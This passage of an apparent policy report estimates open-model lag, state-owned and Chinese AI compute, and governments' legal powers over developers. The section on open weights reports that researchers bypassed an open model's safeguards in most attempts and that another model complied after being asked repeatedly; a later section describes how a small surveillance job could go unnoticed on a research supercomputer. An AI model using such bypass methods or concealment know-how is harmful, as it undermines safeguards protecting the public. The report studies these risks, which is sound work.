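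Developers can also tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. The private results are probably a better guide to how a model will do on a ministry's own work, which no developer has seen.

Finally, the lag changes from day to day. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, only because time had passed. An analyst who measures the lag only on release days will always see it at its smallest.

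All these estimates leave out models that closed developers have not released. Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected cyber defenders. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a similarly capable open model arrived about five months later. By then, the defenders had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A laboratory's own staff may have a longer lead. If they can use a model four months before customers, as may have happened with OpenAI's o3, they are about seven months ahead of the best open model instead of three.

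### Chips, staff and the next release

Downloading a model gives a group the model's capabilities, but not the compute to run many copies of it. At the rate used in the earlier calculation for agents, 24 H100s could run only about 100 agents at once.

A group that wants to depend on nobody also needs engineers who can spread the model across several servers, connect it to other software and keep it running. The group can avoid most of this work by renting the model from a hosting company, but that company could close the group's account. Open models may also need more supervision. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI found that these models struggled even with well-defined tasks from its own work.

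Future open-weight releases are not guaranteed. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but Epoch AI's data list its Muse Spark model of April 2026 as available only through an API. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for nearly two weeks before it released the weights. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, since developers need revenue to pay for their next model. If nobody released a better open model for a year, K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from 93 days to 458, or about 15 months.

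### China's draft export controls

The strongest open models are Chinese, so the Chinese government can influence how many more the world gets. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies (商务部, 2026). The draft would restrict the core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten (荣, 2026). K3.1 Pro has more than 2 trillion parameters, so the draft would cover it.

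The draft exempts technology that is already public, so the controls would not apply to open models that people can already download. A new open release of restricted technology would still count as an export. The ministry told the state news agency Xinhua that such releases would get automatic licenses, more or less as soon as the developer files (*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026).

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Beijing's proposals cover installing restricted models abroad but exclude access through an API. The proposals would make it harder for a foreign ministry to get a private copy of an unpublished Chinese model, but would leave API access, the least independent kind, unrestricted.

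So far the draft has not stopped open releases. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the model came out, when a temporary rule already required companies to register exports of the listed technologies. But Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the options Chinese officials discussed over the summer included keeping the most capable future models inside the country. The government could move toward this by reviewing open releases case by case instead of approving them automatically. Other countries would keep the models they had already downloaded, but they would depend on American developers for better ones. The best American open model is about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

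### What open weights do to control

If a government runs an open model on its own servers, a foreign provider can't withdraw it, though the government still needs chips. Open models give the government's opponents the same protection. When the June order cut foreigners off from Fable 5, they could have switched to GLM-5.2, which was weaker but free to download.

The drawback is that the developer can no longer refuse anyone. Restrictions trained into Claude sometimes stopped Pentagon users, but a ministry with an open model can retrain it to drop such restrictions. Retraining may not even be necessary, since Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, but AISI also had little trouble getting past the safeguards of the open models it tested. When DeepSeek V4-Pro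 refused a task, asking again a few times was enough to make it comply. If the ministry also owns its servers and writes its own software, its own officials are the people most likely to refuse.

Open weights help a government's opponents most with tasks that take little compute. In one Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A small group could afford that, but it would have no way to collect the whole country's messages.

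The original challenge is therefore only half right. Open models make it less important for a country to have its own developer, but they make chip counts more important for comparing groups within the country. When two groups run the same model, the one with more chips can do more work.

### Correcting the measure

An analyst can allow for open models by recording a capability floor, the level of the best open model that anyone with a few servers can run. Each group's entry should then give the group's lead over that floor in months and the scale at which it can run its models. The table applies this to four imaginary groups in one country in December 2026, assuming the same number of agents per chip as before.

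| Group | Best model | Lead over the floor | H100s | Agents at once | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer's staff | Unreleased closed model | About 7 months | 100,000 | 430,000 | The developer's managers |
| Security ministry | Kimi K3.1 Pro | None | 10,000 | 43,000 | Nobody |
| Newspaper | Kimi K3.1 Pro | None | 24 | 100 | Nobody |
| Ordinary subscriber | Public closed model | About 3 months | None | A few | The developer |

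Counting developers and contracts would leave out both the ministry and the newspaper. Measuring capability alone would rank them as equals, although the ministry can run more than 400 times as many agents as the newspaper. The subscriber has a better model than either but can use it only on a small scale and within the developer's rules.

The lead should have separate entries for different kinds of work, because a group three months ahead overall could be six or seven months ahead in cyber. A group that can run both open and closed models needs a scale for each. If it rents chips for its closed model and owns only a few servers, its scale could fall sharply when it has to switch to the open one.

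## Counting compute that governments own

State-owned chips are worth counting separately because an official can use them by giving an order to subordinates, but needs a company's agreement to use its chips. They are worth counting even though governments and universities own a smaller share of listed AI clusters than they did in 2019.

### Five classes of state compute

| Class | What belongs in it | Example | Most useful records |
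|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian research supercomputers | Publicly funded machines for scientists | JUPITER, Germany | Supercomputer lists, procurement notices |
| Military systems | Machines of defense and nuclear-weapons agencies | El Capitan, California | Supercomputer lists, budgets |
| Intelligence and police systems | Agencies' own servers for interception and investigation | Unit 8200's servers, Israel | Audits, parliamentary questions, leaks |
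| Reserved capacity | Company-owned chips set aside for the state | Amazon's classified cloud regions | Contracts, power connections |
| State-owned companies | Firms the government controls through its shares | Humain, Saudi Arabia | Company accounts, export approvals |

State-owned companies belong in a separate class because a government's order may have to go through a board that also answers to other shareholders. China's state-owned companies are the hardest to classify.

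Some machines are hard to classify because one institution funds them and another operates them. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) calls Horizon the most powerful American academic supercomputer. It is at the University of Texas and runs on federal science funding. A federal official could threaten its budget but would need the university's staff to change what it runs. The analyst should classify a machine by who can give its operators orders, and record the funder separately.

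### From public records to chips

An analyst can start with the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. It ranks them on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, while AI mostly uses 8-bit numbers or smaller. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, entered the November 2026 list in 14th place with 220.79 petaFLOPS (quadrillions of operations per second). According to OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing center, each of its chips is 64 times as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones. That ratio varies from chip to chip, so no single factor converts Top500 scores to H100e, and the analyst needs the chip model and the number of chips. Listing is also voluntary, so a secret machine may never appear.

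Laboratories often publish how many servers a machine has, not how many chips. ALCF (2024), the computing center at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, lists 10,624 servers for its Aurora machine with six Intel chips each, a total of 63,744 chips.

Press releases tend to give the largest speed figure available. Argonne's two planned machines, Equinox and Solstice, would have 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and a combined speed of 2,200 exaFLOPS, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*. At 2.5 H100e per chip, they would total 275,000 H100e. Dividing the announced speed by an H100's 8-bit speed gives 1.1 million instead, which is too high because the announced speed is 20 petaFLOPS per chip, about four times a B200's 8-bit speed. Using 4-bit numbers doubles the rated speed, and assuming sparsity doubles it again.

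A system's planned power can be used to check its announced chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives Solstice's planned power as 200 megawatts. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including overheads, 200 megawatts would run 100,000 chips, which matches the announced number.

Budgets give much vaguer estimates of compute. *LUMI AI Factory* (Rißka) reports that LUMI-AI, a European machine due in 2027, will cost €387.8 million. If between half and four fifths of that pays for chips, at €10,000 to €20,000 per H100e, the machine will have between 10,000 and 31,000 H100e. A program's budget is even less useful for estimating compute. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, a US effort to speed up science with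 AI. That money isn't all for chips, so dividing it by a chip price would be meaningless. The $40 million in cloud credits that Microsoft promised the program over three years is easier to convert, since at $2.30 per chip-hour it would rent about 660 H100s for the whole period.

Procurement notices can give a chip model, a minimum performance and a delivery date, but they only describe what an agency wants to buy. Auditors can compare the notice with what arrived and how much of it is in use. For police and intelligence systems, a written parliamentary question may be the only source of an official number. These answers need to be checked for later corrections, as did Microsoft's evidence to the British committee.

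### Chip counts for American and European machines

The private comparison for the first three machines below is Amazon's two campuses in Indiana and Mississippi, which averaged about 435,000 H100e each in January 2026. The private comparison for Lux is the average of the very large sites that Epoch AI was tracking in July, which was at most about 200,000 H100e.

| Machine | Status in late 2026 | Chips | H100e | Share of a large private site |
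|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | Running | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | 10% |
| JUPITER (Germany) | Running | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 | 6% |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | Running | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 | 1% |
| Lux (US) | Running | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X | 10,000 | 5% |
| Equinox (US) | Planned | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 0 now, 25,000 planned | None yet |
| Solstice (US) | Planned | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 0 now, 250,000 planned | None yet |
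| LUMI-AI (Finland) | Due in 2027 | Not published | 0 now | None yet |

The four running machines add up to less than 0.2% of the 44 million H100e in the world in July. Including older machines such as Aurora would raise the total, but even a total ten times as large would be under 2%.

The GH200 contains the same kind of processor as the H100, so it counts as one H100e. insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025) puts JUPITER's AI speed at over 40 exaFLOPS, and slides from the European weather center ECMWF specify that this figure is for 8-bit numbers. Dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed gives at least 20,000 H100e, which is reasonably consistent with the chip count.

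Counts of the EU's AI facilities can mislead as measures of its compute. The EU has 19 "AI factories" and 13 "antennas", according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*, but an AI factory is a hub that gives researchers and start-ups access to a supercomputer. JUPITER's is the only one built around a European exascale machine, according to *JUPITER AI Factory gets underway*, so multiplying JUPITER's chips by 19 would greatly overstate Europe's public compute.

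Equinox shows why the status column matters. NVIDIA (2025) expected it to be available in the first half of 2026, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* promised delivery in 2026. But Argonne National Laboratory's undated page *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". Solstice's design may also have changed, since gentic.news' *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, a machine-written summary of an Nvidia post, says it will use the newer Vera Rubin chips. Neither system should count as installed until someone reports that it is running.

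The government may not own the Argonne machines. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, finds it unclear who is paying for Solstice and thinks Equinox will be a dedicated region of Oracle's cloud. If Oracle owns the chips, they are reserved capacity rather than government-owned compute.

Lux is publicly run but only partly for public use. AMD invested in it alongside the Energy Department. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, and the other half go to AMD and paying partners (a node is a server with eight chips). A private company, Arena Physica, plans to train its next model there, according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026). The Genesis Mission's half equals 200 servers running all year, or about 4,000 H100e. Crediting the government with all of Lux's 10,000 H100e would give a figure two and a half times its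 normal use, though in an emergency it might be able to take the rest.

### Military and intelligence compute

El Capitan is the largest military machine in the table. The three American nuclear-weapons laboratories use it to maintain and modernize the stockpile without test explosions (Newswise, *LLNL Debuts Trio of Systems on New TOP500 List*). Its smaller companion, Tuolumne, is used for unclassified science (ScienceBlog, *El Capitan Supercomputer Dominates Three Global Rankings*). Two more systems, Mission and Vision, should be fully deployed at Los Alamos in 2027 and 2028, but NNSA (2026), the nuclear-weapons agency, gives no chip counts for them.

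Most public information about the rest concerns contracts. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud contract that covers every level of classification, runs to mid-2028 and has a shared ceiling of $9 billion. At $2.30 per chip-hour, the full ceiling would rent about 81,000 H100s for five and a half years. The number actually rented must be far lower, because agencies spend much of their cloud money on storage and ordinary servers, and secure capacity costs more.

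Some of this work runs in dedicated regions, which are data centers that a cloud company sets aside for government customers. Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity to its regions for secret, top-secret and sensitive unclassified work, with construction starting in 2026. If all of that capacity were used for B200s, it would support about 650,000 chips, or 1.6 million H100e, nearly as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. This estimate is an upper limit for planned capacity, and Amazon has not said how it will divide the capacity among the three kinds of region.

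Nobody outside these programs can say how many AI chips the classified regions hold today, how quickly an agency could get more, or which agencies use the chips. The companies that run the regions probably know the first two. Police systems are even less visible, because a local force can buy a few servers as ordinary office equipment.

The EU's planned AI gigafactories show why a count of reserved compute should record how long each reservation lasts as well as its size. EuroHPC JU (2026), the joint body behind Europe's public supercomputers, added the gigafactories to its mandate in January. Under a text from the Council of the EU (2025), the EU can support a site by committing in advance to buy access time worth up to 17% of its capital cost. Suppose a site costs €4 billion to build and €1.2 billion a year to rent in full. With the maximum commitment of €680 million, the EU could rent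 11% of the site's capacity for five years or all of it for almost seven months. Only the second arrangement would put a very large cluster under public control, and only temporarily.

### Diverting a research machine

A civilian supercomputer is a poor measure of what a government could do to its own people. ALCF says researchers from anywhere in the world compete for time at Argonne through peer review and publish their results. A minister who took over such a machine would interrupt hundreds of projects, many of them run by people who could alert journalists. The machine also lacks the right security for this use. Lux, for example, has "Moderate" controls, which allow export-controlled data but are not meant for classified intelligence. OLCF plans stricter controls that would allow personal health records and technical data about weapons, so an analyst should record when they take effect.

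Visibility protects less against small diversions. In the earlier calculation, reading a country's text messages took 43 H100s. Three of Lux's roughly 500 servers would provide that much compute, and scientists waiting in the queue would hardly notice the loss. The administrators might notice an unfamiliar job, but its size would not look unusual because OLCF already sells time for single-server jobs.

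Officials can also change a machine's use openly. OLCF operates Lux for the Energy Department, so an order could pass from the president through the energy secretary and the laboratory's managers to the staff who schedule jobs. Something similar has already happened lawfully. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and it now has half of Lux's time. Most of the mission's goals are scientific, but Burt lists faster weapons design among them.

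More than one authority controls JUPITER. A German program supplied 18 of its first large projects and a European program supplied 15, so a German minister who seized the machine would face complaints from other governments. At Isambard-AI, a British minister would have to go through the University of Bristol, which runs it. Officials would face fewer obstacles at El Capitan, because its users work for the weapons laboratories and outsiders cannot see what it runs. For every machine, the analyst should record who can order a change, who would have to carry it out, and who else would find out.

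### Small holdings and large powers

A government with only 0.1% of the world's AI compute still has enough to surveil text, because even Isambard-AI has more than 100 times the chips that the message-reading task needs.

Larger tasks are a fairer test. Running 500,000 agents took 116,000 H100s, far more than any machine in the table has, but a rich government could rent that many for about $2.3 billion a year if the capacity were available. The Energy Department already combines ownership with renting. Under the same deal as Solstice and Equinox, Oracle agreed to give it immediate access to other AI computing, so the department could gain compute before either machine existed, according to ALCF's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*.

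A government that owns little compute would need a company's cooperation for the heaviest work, unless the law let it compel the company. This limit is weaker when a company has already installed the chips in a cloud region that only the government uses.

An analyst should report three quantities for each agency: the compute it owns, the compute a company has reserved for it, and the compute it could rent within a month. An army that owns 5,000 H100e and has another 100,000 reserved would look weak if the analyst reported only what it owns. But the army would lose the reserved compute if the company withdrew, so the analyst should also record the company's name and how much notice it must give before withdrawing.

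## Estimating the state's share of compute in China

In China it can be hard to tell whether a cluster belongs to the state. A city may pay for the building and a state telecom company may run it, while a private company owns the chips. The central government is also linking many of these sites into a national computing network, and the state's share depends partly on how much control that network gives the government over them.

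### What China has built

The network grew out of the East Data, West Computing program, which moves data processing from crowded eastern cities to western regions with more land and energy. It now has eight hubs and ten data center clusters (Xinhua, *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity*, 2026). In August 2025, the head of the National Data Administration said the hubs had over 60% of new capacity (China Daily, 2025).

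The sites have several kinds of owners. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) describes a public platform with more than 10,000 petaFLOPS, or about 10,000 H100e if the city measured performance at 16-bit precision. China Mobile, a state telecom operator, is building gigawatt-scale parks, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Private companies such as Huawei also have sites in the same hubs.

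Two government bodies run platforms meant to connect this compute. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the China Computing Platform, which works partly as an online shop. Companies can choose from about 2,000 computing products and 300 AI models, according to Zhou's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (Xinhua, 2026). The National Data Administration, which answers to the government's planning commission, has a separate platform for monitoring and scheduling. It is still a test version, according to *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (Yicai, 2026).

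| Part of the network | In place | Approved or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI sites | 52 with over 10,000 chips each | More, including clusters of 100,000 chips |
| Data routes | Over 70 between hubs and other key regions | Standard connections for nearly all public compute by 2028 |
| Regional exchange nodes | Number working unknown | 17 approved |
| Industry ministry's platform | Linked to all 31 provincial-level regions | Fuller integration |
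| National Data Administration's platform | Test version with over 20 schedulers | National version |
| AI capacity | 2,592 exaFLOPS in September 2026 | 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030 |

The figures for routes and nodes come from Guo's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026). An approved node is not necessarily working. Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) reports that at least one cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips was in use by the end of June, but does not name the owner.

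### Reading the official totals

A total in exaFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second) means little without the precision of the numbers. China's industry ministry put the country's total computing power at 280 exaFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 for AI, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). But Gu reports that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put AI computing alone at 725 exaFLOPS that year. The ministry probably used 32-bit numbers and IDC 16-bit ones, which could easily produce the eightfold difference between their AI figures.

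Official figures have since moved to 16-bit precision, so they can't be compared directly with older figures or targets. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 exaFLOPS for June 2025. Putting this in the same series as the ministry's 90 would make China's AI compute appear to have grown almost ninefold in six months. Similarly, the 2023 national plan, translated by CSET, set a target of just over 100 exaFLOPS of AI compute by 2025, but the official figure for that year was 1,590.

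From mid-2025 the official series can be compared with itself:

| End of | AI capacity, exaFLOPS | Growth in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | |
| September 2025 | 1,054 | 34% |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 18% |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16% |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 19% |

The figure for September 2025 is calculated from the 146% growth that Xinhua reports for the following year. The jump at the end of 2025 could reflect a rush of new installations, or officials could have added sites they had missed. The planning commission publishes its own totals, including one of more than 2,450 exaFLOPS for the end of July 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). Adding that total to the series would imply 12% growth in July and only 6% in August and September together, so the two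 bodies probably count differently.

An H100 does about 0.99 petaFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, so one exaFLOPS is about 1,010 H100e. If the official figure for December 2025 used 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, near the bottom of the earlier estimate of 1.5 to 2.8 million for mainland China. If it used 8-bit numbers, it equals only 800,000 H100e, less than the 1.2 million that China had made or legally imported. This supports the 16-bit reading.

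The match is worse for 2026. The official total for June is about 2.2 million H100e, but Epoch AI's estimate that 10% of the world's AI compute went to China implies about 4.4 million. Some chips may not be running yet, and the official inventory may be incomplete. An analyst should report both numbers until someone explains the gap.

Capacity also doesn't measure how much the chips are used. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek行业大模型算力网加速应用生态白皮书*, complain that the state has built a lot of public compute that is not fully used. They work for organizations that develop computing networks, so they have an interest in showing that scattered chips need connecting. But Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports a shortage of Huawei's chips. Both could be right, since a customer who needs thousands of new chips in one place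 gains little from a few hundred old ones in a distant city.

Adding a city's total to Huawei's or a telecom operator's figures can also count the same chips twice. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has more than 125,000 petaFLOPS, 96% of it for AI, according to Lian (2026). That total presumably includes Huawei's campus at Horinger, on the city's outskirts.

### The target for 2030

The industry ministry's 2026–2030 plan for the communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, does set the reported target of 9,800 exaFLOPS, up from 1,590 in 2025. The plan does not state the precision, but the National Data Administration also gave 1,590 for the end of 2025 and labelled it 16-bit, according to Huanqiu's *我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026). The target is therefore very likely also 16-bit, which makes it about 9.9 million H100e.

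The plan's target is about twice the compute Google owned at the end of 2025, but less than a quarter of the world's total in July 2026. Reaching it requires growth of only 44% a year, compared with 146% over the past year. Either the ministry expects growth to slow sharply or it has set a target it is confident of beating. The fourfold increase reported in headlines is measured from China's July 2026 total, while the increase from the plan's own starting point is sixfold.

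The planned spending is roughly consistent with the target. Wallstreetcn reports that new investment in the network should reach about 4 trillion yuan (some $570 billion) over the five years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the cost of that site at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100e, or about $79,000 each. At that price, the money would buy 7.2 million H100e, compared with the 8.3 million the target would add. Some of the money will go to cables and power, but chips should also get cheaper.

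### Where the compute comes from

Official totals do not show how China got its chips, or what its companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate from early 2026 does both:

| Source | H100e | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 16% |
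| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

Smuggled and rented chips make up 52% of this total, encouragingly close to Grunewald's November estimate of almost half. But the share ranges from 37% to 70% if the amounts of smuggled and rented chips are both moved to the ends of ChinaTalk's ranges and the other sources are unchanged.

The legal imports are more useful than their 16% share suggests. They include about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for China and which are rated at only 0.15 H100e each. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 has fast memory and is arguably better than an H100 at running models, so whoever holds the H20s has more compute for monitoring citizens or automating offices than the table shows. The roughly 40,000 licensed H200s that have since reached the mainland would raise legal imports by only about 9%.

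Smuggled chips can end up with unlikely owners. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, a search of technology companies' accounts would have missed the owner.

Rented compute could grow fastest. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a forecast that rented compute will reach 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, the same as ChinaTalk's estimate for all four sources. But that forecast came out in October, before the United States restricted remote access to its chips.

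Chinese-made chips are the part of China's compute most clearly beyond American reach, and Huawei's Horinger data center shows how much compute they can provide. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images to find the buildings with enough cooling equipment for AI servers, and looked for vapor above the cooling towers and blurred fan blades to tell which ones were running. They then worked out which Huawei chips would have been available when each building opened.

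That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger has about 80 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, or 3% of the official national total. China's compute is therefore spread over many sites, and a leader who took over the largest of them would still control only a small part of it.

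### A narrow count and a wide count

The narrow count covers government bodies, public universities and state-owned companies. Nobody has published the figures needed for this count. Epoch AI's ownership data put all Chinese customers in a single category, and official totals do not separate public owners from private ones. The estimate below therefore applies assumed state shares to ChinaTalk's figures.

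| Source | State-owned share, low | State-owned share, high |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 20% | 40% |
| Legal imports | 10% | 20% |
| Smuggled chips | 5% | 15% |
| Chips rented abroad | 0% | 0% |
| **Total in H100e** | **249,000** | **521,000** |
| **Share of mainland compute** | **14%** | **29%** |
| **Share including rented chips** | **9%** | **18%** |

The shares are highest for Chinese-made chips because the ministry's plan pushes the industry to adopt them, and state owners have less freedom to ignore it. They are low but not zero for smuggled chips, since C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) draws on procurement contracts in which Chinese universities and research institutions sought restricted chips. The known renters of large clusters abroad are private companies such as ByteDance. The assumption for Chinese-made chips affects the estimate most, with each ten percentage points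 adding 90,000 H100e, so the best way to improve the estimate would be to find out how many of these chips the telecom operators own.

The wide count adds private companies that the state can direct. A cautious version includes only the compute that the state already monitors. The National Data Administration's platform monitors about 1,450 exaFLOPS, or 59% of the planning commission's July total. Assuming that this covers the state's own chips, applying the same percentage to ChinaTalk's mainland figure gives about 1.1 million H100e. The widest version includes every chip on the mainland, or 1.8 million H100e, which is 64% of the total including rented chips. The wide count excludes rented chips because another government could cut off access to them.

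There is good evidence for the wider count. When Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200, private companies largely did without a chip they wanted. The state also funds a lot of private computing. Guo reports that Bank of China and its partners plan at least 300 billion yuan of financing for the industry. Hohhot spends 50 million yuan a year on vouchers that help companies pay for compute. MIIT steers research too. Its *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* invites companies to apply for support in developing 22 computing technologies. Chinese security laws give officials further ways to demand cooperation.

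But stopping a company from buying a chip is easier than running its data center. The state would need the company's engineers, and taking its chips would disrupt services that millions of people use. Private companies also pursue their own interests where they can, as the smuggled and rented chips show. Their use of Chinese chips is ambiguous evidence of state control. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) describes a planned private cluster in Inner Mongolia, which would be about 80,000 H100e by Epoch AI's figures for the same chip. DeepSeek could be following Beijing's wishes or just buying what is available.

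The wide count also makes comparisons unfair unless the analyst applies it to every country. If Chinese companies' compute counts as the state's because the law could compel them, the compute of American companies that the US government could compel should count as well. The narrow count is the better default for comparing countries, but the wide count is more accurate for judging what China's top leaders could do with some months to prepare.

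Even the low estimate of 249,000 H100e is more than twice the compute needed to run 500,000 agents in the earlier calculation. But those chips belong to many cities, universities and companies, so how much one official could use depends on whether anyone can make them work together.

### Command or marketplace

A scheduling network could in principle solve that problem. If Beijing could send any job to any connected site, it could use scattered public and private chips as a single reserve. That reserve would be more useful for inference than for training because its chips would be far apart.

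The official documents mostly describe a marketplace. The industry ministry's 2025 plan for connecting compute, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for a "market-led" system that the government promotes. The plan covers public compute, meaning capacity offered to outside customers. A 2026 notice from Shanghai's data and communications regulators invites companies to apply as suppliers. Companies that join promise to connect to the city's platforms, report their capacity and provide a stable service. Inviting applications suggests that Shanghai cannot simply order companies to join.

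The same system collects information that would help the state command compute. The official design for the regional and industry nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, includes a gateway that gathers operating data in real time from suppliers, schedulers and applications. Xiamen's 2025 technical guide for its city platform sets out a format for daily reports. In an emergency, officials could use such data to see which sites had free chips and who was using the rest. They would still need someone at each site to remove the existing jobs and start the government's.

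An analyst should therefore check whether the scheduler can place a job on a site whose owner objects, and whether it can stop a job that a paying customer is already running. A platform with neither power is a marketplace, regardless of how much of the network it monitors. A state telecom operator might accept both powers if ordered to. The ministry sent its 2025 plan directly to the telecom operators as well as to provincial regulators, so a chain of command already exists for their part of the network.

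Rivalry within the state is some evidence against central command. The industry ministry and the National Data Administration have built overlapping platforms and issue separate statistics. Cities compete for data centers. Hohhot, for example, offers subsidies and aims to become a "world compute valley". Zhou's report acknowledges that capacity was scattered, regions coordinated poorly and inventories were unclear. Without clear inventories, officials could hardly have been directing all the chips.

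But that could change quickly. Only ten provincial-level regions had joined the ministry's platform in August 2025, according to Zhu (2025), and all 31 had joined 13 months later. Competition for investment also doesn't mean that a city or ministry would refuse a direct order from the top leadership. It is better evidence that a mid-level faction would struggle, because an official in one ministry would have to win over rivals who run another platform and provinces that want to keep their own chips. A real shortage would better show which count is closer to the truth. The narrow count would be about right if private owners kept their chips while state projects waited, and the wide count would be about right if the platforms moved those chips to state projects anyway.

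## Coding governments' legal powers over developers and data centers

The wide count of China's compute includes private chips because officials might be able to order the owners to hand them over. Other governments have similar powers, so a fair comparison has to treat every country's laws the same way. The coder must find out which orders a government can lawfully give to an AI developer or a data center, and who could stop those orders in time.

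### Six powers and six questions

| Power | Example for a developer | Example for a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Report training runs and test results | Report who rents the chips |
| Put state orders first | Serve a ministry before other customers | Run the ministry's jobs first |
| Compel supply or changes | Provide a model without its usual restrictions | Accept the ministry as a customer |
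| Block a release | Keep a new model off the market | Stop hosting a named model |
| Take over a facility | Let officials run the laboratory for a time | Let officials run the site for a time |
| Take ownership | Transfer the shares or the model's weights | Transfer the building and chips |

For each power, the coder records who can invoke it, what emergency it requires, how soon a court or legislature can stop it, how long it lasts, what compensation the government owes, and whether anyone has used it. The coder should also quote the legal text that supports each entry.

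When the concern is a seizure of power, the most important questions about a legal power are who can invoke it and how soon someone can stop its use. A narrow power that one minister can use overnight may be more dangerous than a broad one that first needs a vote in parliament. Coders should record both the legal deadline for stopping the use of a power and how long it took in the most recent case.

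### The United States

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and "require acceptance and performance of such contracts or orders" from any company able to fill them. Neither power requires a declared emergency, and most uses are routine. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so an entry for it should include the date of the latest renewal.

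It is less clear whether the Act could force a developer to change its model. Under Commerce Department regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", or if the supplier does not supply the item ordered. A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms and that it has never supplied an unrestricted model. Another exemption, for items a company makes only for its own use, might protect an unreleased model. But the executive branch wrote these regulations and can amend them.

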